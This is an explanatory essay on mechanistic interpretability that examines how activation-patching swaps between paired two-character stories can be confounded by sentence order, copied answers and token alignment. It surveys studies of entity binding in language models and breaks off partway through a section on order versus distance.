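# Confounds in counterfactual story pairs for swapping agents and outcomes inside language models

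## What a swap between two stories tests, and how it can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and which of those numbers its output depends on. Researchers often use short stories about two characters. If a story says that one person flooded a cellar and another burned a kitchen, a capable language model can correctly name who caused the flood. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model stored the fact that a particular person caused the flood, or found the sentence about the flood and read the name there.

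Researchers try to tell such accounts apart by running the model on two stories, copying some internal activity from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as their account predicts. This technique, called a "swap" here, is also known as activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Two stories usually differ in several ways at once, so the answer can change as predicted for a reason other than the one being tested. Most of the evidence on this comes from short templated stories and open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and edit), and it may not carry over to long, natural text.

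### Where a swap takes place

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention, one part of each layer, moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

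The last token of the prompt (often a question mark, or the colon after "Answer") can draw on the whole story and the question. The model computes its next word from the vector at that token, so whatever determines the answer must reach it by the top layer. Researchers therefore often intervene there. A site is a layer and a token position, or some part of the vector there.

The result of a swap can depend heavily on which token's vector is copied and at which layer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) compared two tokens, using prompts about general facts, not stories. Copying the last token's vector from one prompt to another carried over the entity only about 2.4% of the time in early and middle layers, but 88–97% of the time in late ones. Copying the vector at the entity's own token carried it over 90–100% of the time in early and middle layers, but 2–4% of the time in late ones. Someone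 who tried only the last token in early layers would have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about the entity at that depth, because the information was at the entity's own token.

### The procedure

Here are two stories that differ in who caused the flood.

- **Base story:** "Nora opened the valve and the cellar flooded. Paul lit the stove and the kitchen burned. Who caused the flood?" The answer is Nora.
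- **Source story:** "Nora lit the stove and the kitchen burned. Paul opened the valve and the cellar flooded. Who caused the flood?" The answer is Paul.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the last token's vector, after some middle layer, holds the agent of the flood. The test then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the source story and save the vector at that site.
2. Run the model on the base story, and when it reaches the same site, overwrite the vector with the saved one.
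3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.
4. Compare that answer with the one the hypothesis predicts.

Step 2 changes only one vector. The vectors at all the story's own tokens still come from the base story, and later layers can still attend to them. So if the copied vector specifies where to retrieve information from, the model will retrieve it from the base story.

Papers use different names for the two inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the method, uses "base" and "source". Others use "original" and "counterfactual", or "receiver" and "donor". In papers that use "clean" and "corrupted", the clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour of interest. It is often the base, but researchers copy in both directions, so in some experiments it is the source.

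### The prediction and the score

The predicted answer in step 4 comes from a causal model, a small program that the researcher writes as a guess at how the language model works. The program consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each. For the flood story, it needs one intermediate variable, the agent of the flood, and one rule, which is to answer with that agent. To get a prediction, the researcher performs the swap on the program too. The program sets the variable to Paul when it runs on the source story. The researcher then runs it on the base story with the variable forced to Paul, and it answers "Paul".

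In this case the prediction happens to equal the source story's own answer. It needn't. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the procedure with two-digit addition. The base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the variable is the carried one. The base sum carries a one and the source sum doesn't. Forcing the carry to zero in the base therefore turns 42 into 32. If the swap had no effect the answer would stay at 42, and if it copied the source's answer the result would be 77, so an answer of 32 is hard to get by accident. (The benchmark's own methods found only weak signs of a carry variable in real language models. The example shows what a good prediction looks like, and little about how models add.)

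Swap accuracy is the share of swaps after which the language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

swap accuracy = swaps with the predicted answer ÷ all swaps

This measure is usually called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines it over every ordered pair of inputs, but notes that researchers sample pairs in practice because there are far too many to run. *MIB* counts only pairs where the model answers both inputs correctly before any swap, because otherwise an ordinary mistake about the story would count as a failure of the hypothesis.

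Swap accuracy can be well below 100% even for a network that never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues give a toy network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four possible inputs. It adds two hidden units and outputs "true" when the sum is more than 1. The hypothesis is that the first unit stands for A and the second for B. When A and B are both true, the units are 0.50 and 0.55. When A is true and B is false, the first unit is 0.45. If that value is copied into the run where both are true, the output should stay the same under the hypothesis, because A is true in both runs. Instead, the sum drops to 1.00 and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong in this way, for a swap accuracy of 81.25%. The first unit also responds slightly to B, which can't be detected by checking the network's ordinary answers.

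### Three explanations, one answer

Swap accuracy can also be misleadingly high, and for stories this is the bigger worry. As Heimersheim and Nanda put it, a successful swap locates only the activity that deals with the difference between the two prompts. In their example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Copying activity from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while copying from an Italian translation finds where it handles the language. So one should list every difference between the two inputs before interpreting a swap.

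The flood stories use the same words, the same question and the same order of names. By design, they differ in who caused the flood. They also differ in the correct answer word and in the position of the flood, which is the first fact in the base story and the second in the source. The copied vector could encode any of these three differences.

| What the site might hold | Its value in the source run | What follows in the base run | Predicted answer |
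|---|---|---|---|
| The agent of the flood | Paul | The flood's agent becomes Paul | Paul |
| Which fact to read | The second | The second fact is about Paul and the stove | Paul |
| The answer word | "Paul" | The model outputs the word | Paul |
| The event in the question | The flood | The flood is still Nora's doing | Nora |

Suppose the swap works and the model outputs "Paul". A researcher who considered only the first row would report that the model represents who caused the flood. But according to the second row, the copied vector contains nothing about Paul or floods. It is a pointer to the second fact, and the model uses it in the base story to retrieve "Paul", who appears there next to a stove. According to the third row, the model had already computed its answer to the source story, and the swap copied that answer into the base story.

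A base and source story form a confounded pair if the hypothesis and some rival explanation predict the same answer after the swap. The flood stories are confounded in two ways, but the answer "Paul" is still evidence against the explanation in the last row. The question is the same in both stories, so swapping a site that held only the event asked about would have left the answer as "Nora". A swap supports a hypothesis only against rivals that predict a different answer for the same pair.

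Running more pairs from this template doesn't help distinguish the first three explanations. Even across a thousand pairs with new names and new accidents, they agree on every pair, so if one has a swap accuracy of 100%, all three do. Adding a few pairs on which two explanations disagree helps only a little, because their swap accuracies can differ by at most the share of such pairs. If 50 pairs in 1,000 separate the hypothesis from a rival, and the rival is right every time, the hypothesis still scores 95%.

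Something similar happened in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which studied imperfect scores using a small model trained to compute "(A and B) or C". One site scored about 78% on the hypothesis that it held the final answer, but it seems to have tracked only C. Whenever "A and B" is false, the final answer equals C, so those inputs can't distinguish the two explanations.

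### The rivals in real models

Experiments in which each explanation predicts a different answer have found both pointers and copied answers at the same token, a few layers apart.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In their example, the base story mentions beer first, and its answer is coffee. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is tea, the first drink it mentions. They then copied the vector at the final colon from the source story into the base story, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Beyond layer 56, the model gave the source story's answer, "tea", in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink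 in the base story, so the model would give this answer if the copied vector pointed to the first drink. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, reports a similar progression for lists of facts, where the copied vector first selects a fact by its order of mention and carries the answer's content only in later layers.

If the stories were about floods instead of drinks, that model would quite likely output "Paul" throughout both ranges of layers. The researcher would see one continuous success and attribute it to the agent of the flood. This extrapolates from drinks to agents, but nothing in the flood pair seems likely to expose the mistake.

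A design by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, takes the idea further, though with pictures in place of stories. They showed a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The base and source differed in both the image and the question, and the researchers chose the letters so that five outcomes each gave a different one:

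- the swap changes nothing;
- it copies the source's answer;
- it moves a pointer to the panel where the source's answer was;
- it moves the source's request, which the model then looks up in the base image;
- it moves the source's layout, in which the model then looks up the base's own request.

Swaps at the colon before the answer changed nothing in at least 99.6% of cases up to layer 20. From layer 23 to layer 29, the model gave the pointer's letter, and from layer 30 it gave the copied letter in at least 95% of cases. The request and the layout each accounted for at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. If the pointer's letter and the copied letter had been the same, the results from layer 23 upwards would have looked like a single effect.

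Which explanations a pair can separate depends on what changes between the two inputs. In *MIB*'s multiple-choice task, the swapped activations might encode the correct option's position or its letter. The benchmark includes pairs that change the position, the letters, or both. If only the position changes, both explanations predict the same letter. If only the letters change, the predictions differ, but the position explanation predicts the base input's original answer, which is also the result if the swap has no effect. If both change, the two explanations predict different letters, and neither is the base's answer. *MIB* also warns that naive ways of sampling source inputs can leave out the crucial cases.

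Even story pairs designed to separate mechanisms can leave a confound. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They built pairs in which finding the answer by its place in the list, by the word it goes with, or by a pointer directly to the answer word would each predict a different word. But the direct pointer still predicted the same word as a plain copy of the answer, as they acknowledged. To tell those two apart, they needed a second set of pairs, in which the source's answer does not appear in the base text.

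## Sentence order: telling who acted from who was mentioned first

The source story in the flood example differs from the base story by two edits. One exchanges the agents, so that Paul floods the cellar and Nora burns the kitchen. The other reverses the two sentences. Together they leave the names in their old order, Nora and then Paul, which makes the pair look better controlled than it is. Making one edit at a time gives two sources:

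- **Agents exchanged:** "Paul opened the valve and the cellar flooded. Nora lit the stove and the kitchen burned. Who caused the flood?" The answer is Paul.
- **Sentences reordered:** "Paul lit the stove and the kitchen burned. Nora opened the valve and the cellar flooded. Who caused the flood?" The answer is Nora.

The base story stays as it was, with Nora's flood first and Paul's fire second. These are the predicted answers after a swap at the last token:

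| What the site might hold | Original source | Agents exchanged | Sentences reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent of the flood | Paul | Paul | Nora |
| Which fact to read, by order of mention | Paul | Nora | Paul |
| The answer word | Paul | Paul | Nora |
| The event in the question | Nora | Nora | Nora |
| Nothing relevant | Nora | Nora | Nora |

In the agents-exchanged source, the flood is still the first fact. A pointer to the first fact leads to Nora in the base story, so the answer doesn't change. In the reordered source, the flood is the second fact, and a pointer to the second fact leads to Paul in the base story, although Nora caused the flood in both the reordered source and the base story. An answer of "Paul" here is hard to reconcile with the agent hypothesis.

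Neither source is enough alone, because each hypothesis predicts no change for one of them, and swapping at a site with no effect also produces no change. Pooling the two kinds of pair into one score is misleading for the same reason. Scored against the agent hypothesis, a site with no effect gets 0% on agents-exchanged pairs and 100% on reordered pairs. An even mixture gives 50%, which could be mistaken for partial support for the hypothesis.

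The answer word is the agent's name in every column. Changing the sentence order can't separate the two, because the question asks for the agent.

### An answer that belongs to neither story

The drinks experiment by Prakash and colleagues used a source story that was reordered and changed in one other way. The stories in their dataset, CausalToM, end with a question about what one character believes a container holds. They wrote new stories because changing one event in an existing story can make the rest incoherent. In one story from BigToM, an older benchmark, somebody opens a gate and releases a flood. If an experimenter edits the story so that the gate stays shut, the rest still describes a flood and no longer makes sense. In CausalToM, the characters, containers and drinks can vary independently. The experiments used only cases that the model answered correctly before any swap.

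In their example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is coffee. The source puts Carla and her cup first and also replaces both drinks, so that her cup now holds tea. Here is what each change contributes:

| Change made to the source | Swap has no effect | Order pointer | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drinks only | coffee | coffee | tea |
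| Reordering only | coffee | beer | coffee |
| Both | coffee | beer | tea |

If only the drinks differ in the source story, a working pointer looks like a failed swap. A copied answer looks like one if only the sentence order changes. A working pointer, a copied answer and a failed swap produce three different words only when the source has both changes.

The swap at the final colon could therefore reveal a pointer in the middle layers, where the model answered "beer", and a copied answer in the late layers, where it answered "tea". "Beer" is also evidence against a name-based lookup, because if the copied vector had specified "Carla's cup", the model would have looked up that cup in the base story and answered "coffee". Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model uses the pointer to fetch the drink between layers 52 and 56.

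They found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They also tested for it on BigToM, taking the base and source from unrelated stories. The source's answer was "thrilling plot", the first of the two states in its story, and the base's answer was "almond milk", the second state in its story. The swap produced "oat milk", the base story's first state, at layers 33 to 51, and "thrilling plot" after layer 59. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all the CausalToM experiments with BigToM's stories. The directions in the vector that carried the pointer also differed between the two datasets.

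The same method works for agents, with both people in the reordered source renamed: "Omar lit the stove and the kitchen burned. Vera opened the valve and the cellar flooded. Who caused the flood?" When a site is swapped from this source into the base story, the answer stays "Nora" if the site has no effect, becomes "Paul" if it holds an order pointer, and becomes "Vera" if it holds the agent or the answer word.

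The base story has only two facts, so "Paul" is the only other name and "beer" the only other drink. A swap that merely damaged the correct answer could therefore make the model give the other one by default. Longer stories reduce this risk. Prakash and colleagues repeated their experiments without visibility statements on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and reported the same mechanism.

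### Ordering IDs

A pointer to the first or second fact can work only if something at the story's own tokens marks them as first or second. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs. The term comes from *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024). They studied texts that place seven objects in seven boxes: "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on. They collected the model's vectors for the boxes and looked for the directions along which the vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters.

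Dai and colleagues then pushed the vector for the first box along that direction in equal steps and had the model complete "Box Z contains the". The seven objects in one text were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one to six steps, the model's completions were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so it repeated "map" and skipped "coat". They explain this by saying that each position in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay inside a range or jump over one.

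In these texts, the third object is always in the third box, so they can't show whether the marks encode order or only which items belong together. Prakash and colleagues came closer to isolating order by using a source that had the same characters, containers and drinks in the same combinations as the base, and differed only in the order of the two sentences. They copied the vector at "beer" in the source onto "beer" in the base, and did the same for "coffee". The word at each site, the person who poured the drink and the container it went into were therefore the same in both runs.

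This swap changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38. It should have done nothing if the vector at "beer" held only the fact that Bob's bottle contains beer. On their account, the model answers the question about Carla's cup by looking up the drink marked "second", which is "beer" after the swap.

A swap can also fail at a site that does carry order. In a further experiment, Prakash and colleagues copied the vectors at the characters and containers from a reordered source. At layers 20 to 34, this changed the answer to the other drink, but only when they froze the drinks' vectors at their base-run values. When they let the model recompute those vectors, swap accuracy was low. The change to Carla's mark had spread to both her drink and the question, so the two still matched and the model still answered with her drink. Anyone who ran only the unfrozen version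 might conclude that the names carry no ordering information.

Feng and Steinhardt had already seen this cancellation in a simpler task in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave LLaMA 30B texts saying which country's capital each of two people lives in. They estimated the average difference between the first and second person's vectors, and used it to swap the two people's marks without changing their names. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Swapping the countries' marks instead lowered it to at most 3%, and swapping both restored it to at least 97%.

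### Facts, names or sentences

"Order" could still mean the order of names, agents or facts, because in the flood stories the second name is also the second agent and belongs to the second fact. Zhou designed several tests to separate these possibilities, using lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Zhou's basic measurement compares two questions about the same text, rather than two stories. He changes the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats and records how the last token's vector changes at one late-middle layer. He then reverses the order of the two facts and measures the change between the same questions again. If the vector represents the person named in the question, the two changes should point the same way, with a cosine near 1. If it represents whether that person was mentioned first or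 second, they should point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. The cosines were −0.93 in Qwen, −0.82 in Gemma and −0.85 in Llama. When Zhou kept the order and used new names and foods, the change kept its direction, with mean cosines of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 respectively.

The name-based pattern does appear in a model that can hardly do the task. Zhou repeated the measurement on publicly released training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion training tokens, the reversal cosine was +0.98, as the name account predicts, and the model answered 1.3% of questions correctly. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine had fallen to −0.61 and the model answered half of the questions correctly.

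Reversing two facts also reverses the two names, so this test can't separate the effect of fact order from that of name order. To separate them, Zhou gave one fact two subjects. One list begins "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear" and continues with two more facts, each about one person. Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the vector for such questions with the average vector for each position, taken from ordinary lists. The vector was closer to the average for the fact's position than for the name's position in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

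He then tested whether this affects the answer. He averaged the change between questions about, say, the second and fourth facts to get a vector, which he added to the last token in a new text to redirect the model from one fact to the other. For Carol, the starting point could be 2, by the order of facts, or 3, by the order of names. Vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the predicted answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Vectors chosen by the order of names did so in 0% of cases in all three. So the pointer seems to follow the order of facts, although Llama's low figure leaves much unexplained.

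The test most similar to the flood design is Zhou's test with rearranged facts. Each text states four facts, in which two people each do the same two things. For example, Alice eats an apple and carries a pear, and then Bob eats a plum and carries a peach. With the facts in this order, Zhou measured the average change between a question about one person and the same question about the other. He then added this vector in texts that state the facts in a different order. If the vector encoded the move from one person to the other, it should still work there. If it encoded a move between positions in the order of mention, it should mostly fail, and a vector chosen to match the new orders should do better.

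| Share of predicted answers when the question changes person | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the same pair of questions | 9.0% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
| Vector for the new orders of mention | 69.7% | 40.8% | 15.7% |
| The text's own vector for the other question | 90.2% | 79.2% | 29.8% |

The last row shows the effect of replacing the whole vector with the one the model computes for the other question, which is the limit of what a change at this site can do. Llama's 15.7% looks less poor against a limit of 29.8%. For changes of action instead of person, Llama's limit is only 11.8%, so we can learn nothing about Llama from the test.

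All these edits add an average difference, whereas a swap copies a whole vector from another text. Zhou also tested swaps, using lists of four facts so that an answer damaged by the swap would not automatically match the predicted one. He first copied the vector from a source question about a different fact than the base question. The model then answered with the base text's fact at the same position in the list as the source's fact in 80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama. As a control, he copied the vector from a source question about the same fact as the base question, and the model gave those answers in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases.

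Order of mention can also mean the order in which a text first introduces things, which later sentences need not follow. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which several people each have several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found two indices in the model's vectors, one for the person and one for the type of relation. They then shuffled the attributes of the second and third people, but not the first. Instead of following the shuffled order, the relation index largely kept the order in which the first person's attributes had introduced the relations. A mapping fitted on the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect), and the reverse also held. Reordering two sentences in a story pair may therefore not reorder the indices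 if an opening line, such as "Nora and Paul shared a house", has already introduced both people. A reordered source should come in two versions, one with the opening names reversed and one without.

### Nuisance or mechanism

If the question is whether the model represents who caused the flood, order of mention is a confound that a good design should remove. But the model may use that order to identify the agent, and then removing it would remove the thing under study.

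Feng and Steinhardt's work offers some support for the nuisance view. They describe the marks as abstract "binding IDs", which show that a person and a country belong together. To test whether position matters, they altered the model's positional information so that the vectors of the two people swapped places. The answers hardly changed, though they should have switched if position alone did the binding. This does not rule out ordering, because the intervention moved vectors that the model had already computed from sentences in their original order. Feng and Steinhardt themselves number the marks by first pair, second pair and so on, and marks that the model assigns by order of mention would give the same result.

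Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, give another reason to control for the form of a text. In four language models, the similarity between whole-sentence representations followed syntax and did not reflect whether the same person acted. Some attention heads (the units in each layer that move information between tokens) did capture who did what to whom, independently of syntax. Copying a whole vector could therefore mostly transfer the sentence's form, without isolating the narrower site that holds information about roles.

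The evidence for order as the mechanism comes from experiments by Prakash and colleagues, Zhou, and Dai and colleagues. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order, regardless of content, as a common finding about how language models match entities to attributes. Order is probably only part of the mechanism, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that its role weakens in the middle of long lists, where the other two mechanisms they identified contribute more.

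*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) found a different limit in multiple-choice questions, where the copied activity carried a pointer to the position of the chosen option. When the source labelled its options with digits and the base used the original labels, the base answer moved to the source's position in 92.4–95.8% of pairs. When the base used digits, its answer followed the source in only 45.3–49.3% of pairs, even though the model answered 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model's answers to digit-labelled questions didn't depend on the same kind of pointer alone. A pointer that works well with one wording of the base story may therefore fail with another.

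In short templated texts, the evidence favours order of mention as the mechanism at the last token in the middle layers. Using only agents-exchanged pairs prevents an order pointer from being mistaken for an agent. But if the model finds the agent through a pointer, the swap will change nothing at the layers where the pointer operates, and the researcher may wrongly report that those layers play no part in finding the agent. Randomising the order across pairs also obscures the pointer, because a consistent pointer then produces a middling score with no clear explanation. It is better to record the order in each pair and score the pointer's prediction alongside the agent's.

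Showing that the model relies on order requires reordered pairs, but that result would not mean the model has no information about who did what. A pointer to the second fact is useful only if the model has already worked out that the second fact is the one about the flood. In CausalToM, the vector at each drink carries marks for both its character and its container, and the question has to match both. Information about who acted would then lie in which marks occur together at the story's tokens. The last token would receive only the result, so a swap there would miss that information.

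It is less certain that this carries over to questions about agents. In CausalToM and most of Zhou's lists, the answer, such as the drink or the food, comes at the end of a clause, whereas the answer to "Who caused the flood?" is a name that comes before the event. Attention runs only backwards, so the vector at "Nora" can't contain anything about the flood that follows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the answer comes first in its group, models supplement order mainly with a direct pointer to the answer word. Order still dominated for the first and last groups in their lists, and a two-sentence story has only a first and a last group. I therefore expect models to still use the order pointer in the flood stories, though nobody seems to have tested this.

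Zhou did ask for agents in one experiment, with facts such as "Alice loves Bob" and questions of both forms, "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" The last token's vector reflected the order of the fact and which of its two people the question asked for. Together these accounted for 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation between questions in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, while the identity of the person named in the question accounted for none. All the sentences in this experiment were active, so the agent was always the first person mentioned. The vector could therefore reflect either the role of the person asked for or that person's position in the sentence.

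Passive sentences would distinguish who acted from who was mentioned first. Suppose the base story contains "Nora pushed Paul", the source contains "Paul was pushed by Nora", and both ask who did the pushing. Both stories have the same agent and the same order of facts. If the copied vector encodes the agent's role, the answer stays "Nora", but if it encodes the second person in the sentence, the answer becomes "Paul".

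## Token position and length: aligning stories that do not match word for word

If each word is one token, "Nora pushed Paul" has three tokens and "Paul was pushed by Nora" has five. "Nora" is the first token of one sentence and the fifth of the other. A swap at the last token of the prompt avoids this mismatch, because every prompt has one last token. To swap at "Nora", a researcher must decide which token of the source corresponds to which token of the base.

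Length causes another problem, which also affects swaps at the last token. The copied vector might encode a location, such as "the tenth token" or "13 tokens back", and the right agent may always be at that location in stories built from one template. Giving all stories the same length solves the alignment problem but makes this one worse.

### When the indices slip

Suppose the flood story is about Ottoline instead of Nora, and the tokenizer splits her name into "Ott" and "oline". All the other words are one token each. The source story swaps the agents, so Paul floods the cellar and Ottoline burns the kitchen.

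| Index | Base story | Source story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ott | Paul |
| 2 | oline | opened |
| 3 | opened | the |
| 8 | cellar | flooded |
| 9 | flooded | full stop |
| 10 | full stop | Ott |
| 11 | Paul | oline |
| 12 | lit | lit |

Copying by index at token 2 puts a verb's vector where the vector for the second half of a name should be. At token 9, it replaces the vector for "flooded" with that of a full stop. The stories match again from token 12 onwards because each contains the same two names, which also makes their total lengths equal. Checking that the prompts are equally long therefore wouldn't reveal the error.

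The swap will most likely fail, and the researcher may take this as evidence that the site holds no information about the agent. The swap could also seem to succeed, because damage to Ottoline's name may leave "Paul" as the default answer.

Averaging over many pairs hides such errors. If half of the names have two tokens, the average score for token 2 mixes names with verbs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) addresses this in the search for circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that produce a given behaviour. The search has to average each connection's score over many examples, and averaging by token index assumes that all examples line up perfectly. The paper instead uses a schema, which divides every prompt into consecutive spans and labels each by its role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" gets the label "Subject". "Black Plague" gets the same label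 in another example, so the method treats both as one position despite their different lengths.

### Deciding what corresponds to what

A schema for the flood stories might define spans by order of mention, such as the first agent, first action and first event, or by event, such as the agent of the flood and the agent of the fire. The two schemas match the same tokens unless a source story reverses the order of the sentences.

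The choice affects what a swap tests. In the stories about Nora and Paul, for example, the event token is "flooded" or "burned", and Nora's flood comes first in the base story. The table shows how the source token differs from the base token it overwrites.

| Source story | Match by | Copied token | Overwritten token | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged | Order or word | "flooded" (Paul, first) | "flooded" (Nora, first) | Agent |
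| Sentences reordered | Order | "burned" (Paul, first) | "flooded" (Nora, first) | Event and agent |
| Sentences reordered | Word | "flooded" (Nora, second) | "flooded" (Nora, first) | Order |
| Both changes | Order | "burned" (Nora, first) | "flooded" (Nora, first) | Event |
| Both changes | Word | "flooded" (Paul, second) | "flooded" (Nora, first) | Agent and order |

With both changes, only the matching rule determines whether the same two stories test the event alone or a mixture of agent and order. Readers therefore need to know the rule when a paper reports a swap "at the event token".

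Matching by word has the advantage that the word itself can't explain the result. Prakash and colleagues matched this way when they copied the vector at "beer" onto "beer", and so did Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Their base text describes a pen in box A and then a ball in box Q, and their source text gives the same facts in reverse order. They copied the source vectors at "A" and "Q" onto the same letters in the base text, then asked which box held the ball. The correct answer is Q in both texts, but exchanging the order marks should make the model answer "A". Gemma-2-2B answered "A" when they copied the vectors in roughly layers 12 to 19.

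Another common rule is to count tokens from the end of the prompt, but this fails across models because chat models wrap the question in templates of different lengths. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) copied the vectors at four tokens, including the question mark and the colon after it. The question mark is the eighth token from the end in Qwen2.5 and the twelfth in Qwen3, so they matched the four tokens by role.

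### Names and phrases of several tokens

Once the spans match, the researcher still has to choose a token within each. The last token of a name is usually a better choice than an earlier one, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If "Ottoline" is split into "Ott" and "oline", only the vector at "oline" can reflect the whole name.

Most of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks use names and attributes of one token each, but in one task the attribute is a biography, typically a sentence long. They replaced only the vector at the biography's first token. Swapping people worked, but swapping biographies failed, which they attribute to a biography's content being spread across many tokens. Someone who saw only the failure might have concluded that the model stores biographies differently from countries.

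Another of their tasks gave the Tulu-13B model a multiple-choice question. The options were "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" in the base, and "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" in the source. Copying only the vectors at "ative" and the whitespace after it almost completely changed the answer to the source's. Those tokens are the same in both texts, so their vectors must have carried the letter before them.

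Some of the information about a name also moves to the token after it. Feng and Steinhardt found this in LLaMA-30B and so included that token in every swap of a person. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the object named in the question, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after the object reduced it to 8%, although blocking attention to that token alone lowered accuracy by only one point. A swap limited to the name can therefore leave a usable copy of the base's information in the next token.

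Averaging the vectors of all a name's tokens avoids having to choose one, but averages seem better suited to comparing names than to swapping them. The average includes the vectors of early tokens, which are computed without the rest of the name, and it may be unlike any vector that later layers normally receive. If the base name has two tokens, the researcher must also decide whether to overwrite one or both.

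A padding word can align names of different lengths. In "Then Paul opened the valve", "Paul" is at token 2, the same position as "oline". However, if "Then" appears only before short names, it becomes a clue to who the agent is. To avoid this, "Then" would have to appear equally often before each agent, or before both names in every story, but that would bring back the difference in length. Software often pads the shorter prompts in a batch with blank tokens that attention ignores. Putting the blanks first aligns the ends of the prompts, but not the names.

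| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal token counts | Indices line up | Fewer usable names; position and order change together |
| Matching by role | Works at any length | Needs labelled spans and a choice of token in each |
| Matching by word | Rules out the word as an explanation | Works only for words that both stories contain |
| Averaging a name's tokens | One vector per name | The average may be an unnatural input |
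| Padding | Lines up chosen tokens | The padding can become a clue |

Matching tokens by their role in the story, using the last token of each name and the token after it, seems the best default. Using story pairs with equal token counts is simpler, but it also requires a set of stories with unequal lengths to control for position.

### What rotary encoding does to a copied vector

Most open-weight models encode position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts inside attention. An attention head computes a "query" from the later token's vector and a "key" from the earlier token's. The larger their dot product, the more the later token draws on the earlier one. RoPE first rotates the query and the key by angles proportional to their token indices. If the later token has index m and vector x_m, and the earlier one has index n and vector x_n, the score is

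score = (R_m W_q x_m)ᵀ (R_n W_k x_n) = (W_q x_m)ᵀ R_(n−m) (W_k x_n)

W_q and W_k are the head's weight matrices, and R_m is the rotation for index m. The rotations partly cancel, leaving only the difference between the indices. In the flood story about Nora and Paul, "Paul" is token 10 and the question mark is token 23, so the remaining rotation is for a distance of 13 tokens. Adding a hundred words before the story would not change it.

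Feng and Steinhardt point out that RoPE applies its rotation in every layer and doesn't write it into the residual stream. So if "Paul" is token 19 in the source and token 10 in the base, the effect of a swap depends on which activations the researcher copies.

- **Copying the residual vector:** Later layers compute a new key from the vector and rotate it for index 10. To the question mark, the copied "Paul" is 13 tokens back, like the original.
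- **Copying the stored key:** Models keep the keys of earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. If the software stores keys after rotation, the copied key keeps the angle for index 19. It occupies the tenth slot, but to the question mark it is four tokens back.

A researcher can rotate a stored key to correct for the nine-token difference, or copy the key before RoPE rotates it. Attention also copies content through values, which need no correction because RoPE doesn't rotate them.

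A copied residual vector can still carry information about position. The layers below the site computed the vector using distances in the source story, so the copy includes anything they derived from those distances. In older models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token at the input, the copy can also directly encode the source token's index.

After a swap at the last token, the later layers compute a new query from the copied vector at the base story's token index. If that vector makes a head attend to keys 13 tokens back, the head will also attend 13 tokens back in the base story. In models with RoPE, distance is therefore a plausible alternative to order of mention as an explanation of the swap's effect.

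### Order or distance

In the original flood stories, every sentence about an accident has nine tokens. The second agent is always token 10 and 13 tokens before the question mark, so pointers to the second fact, the tenth token and the token 13 back would all lead to the same name.

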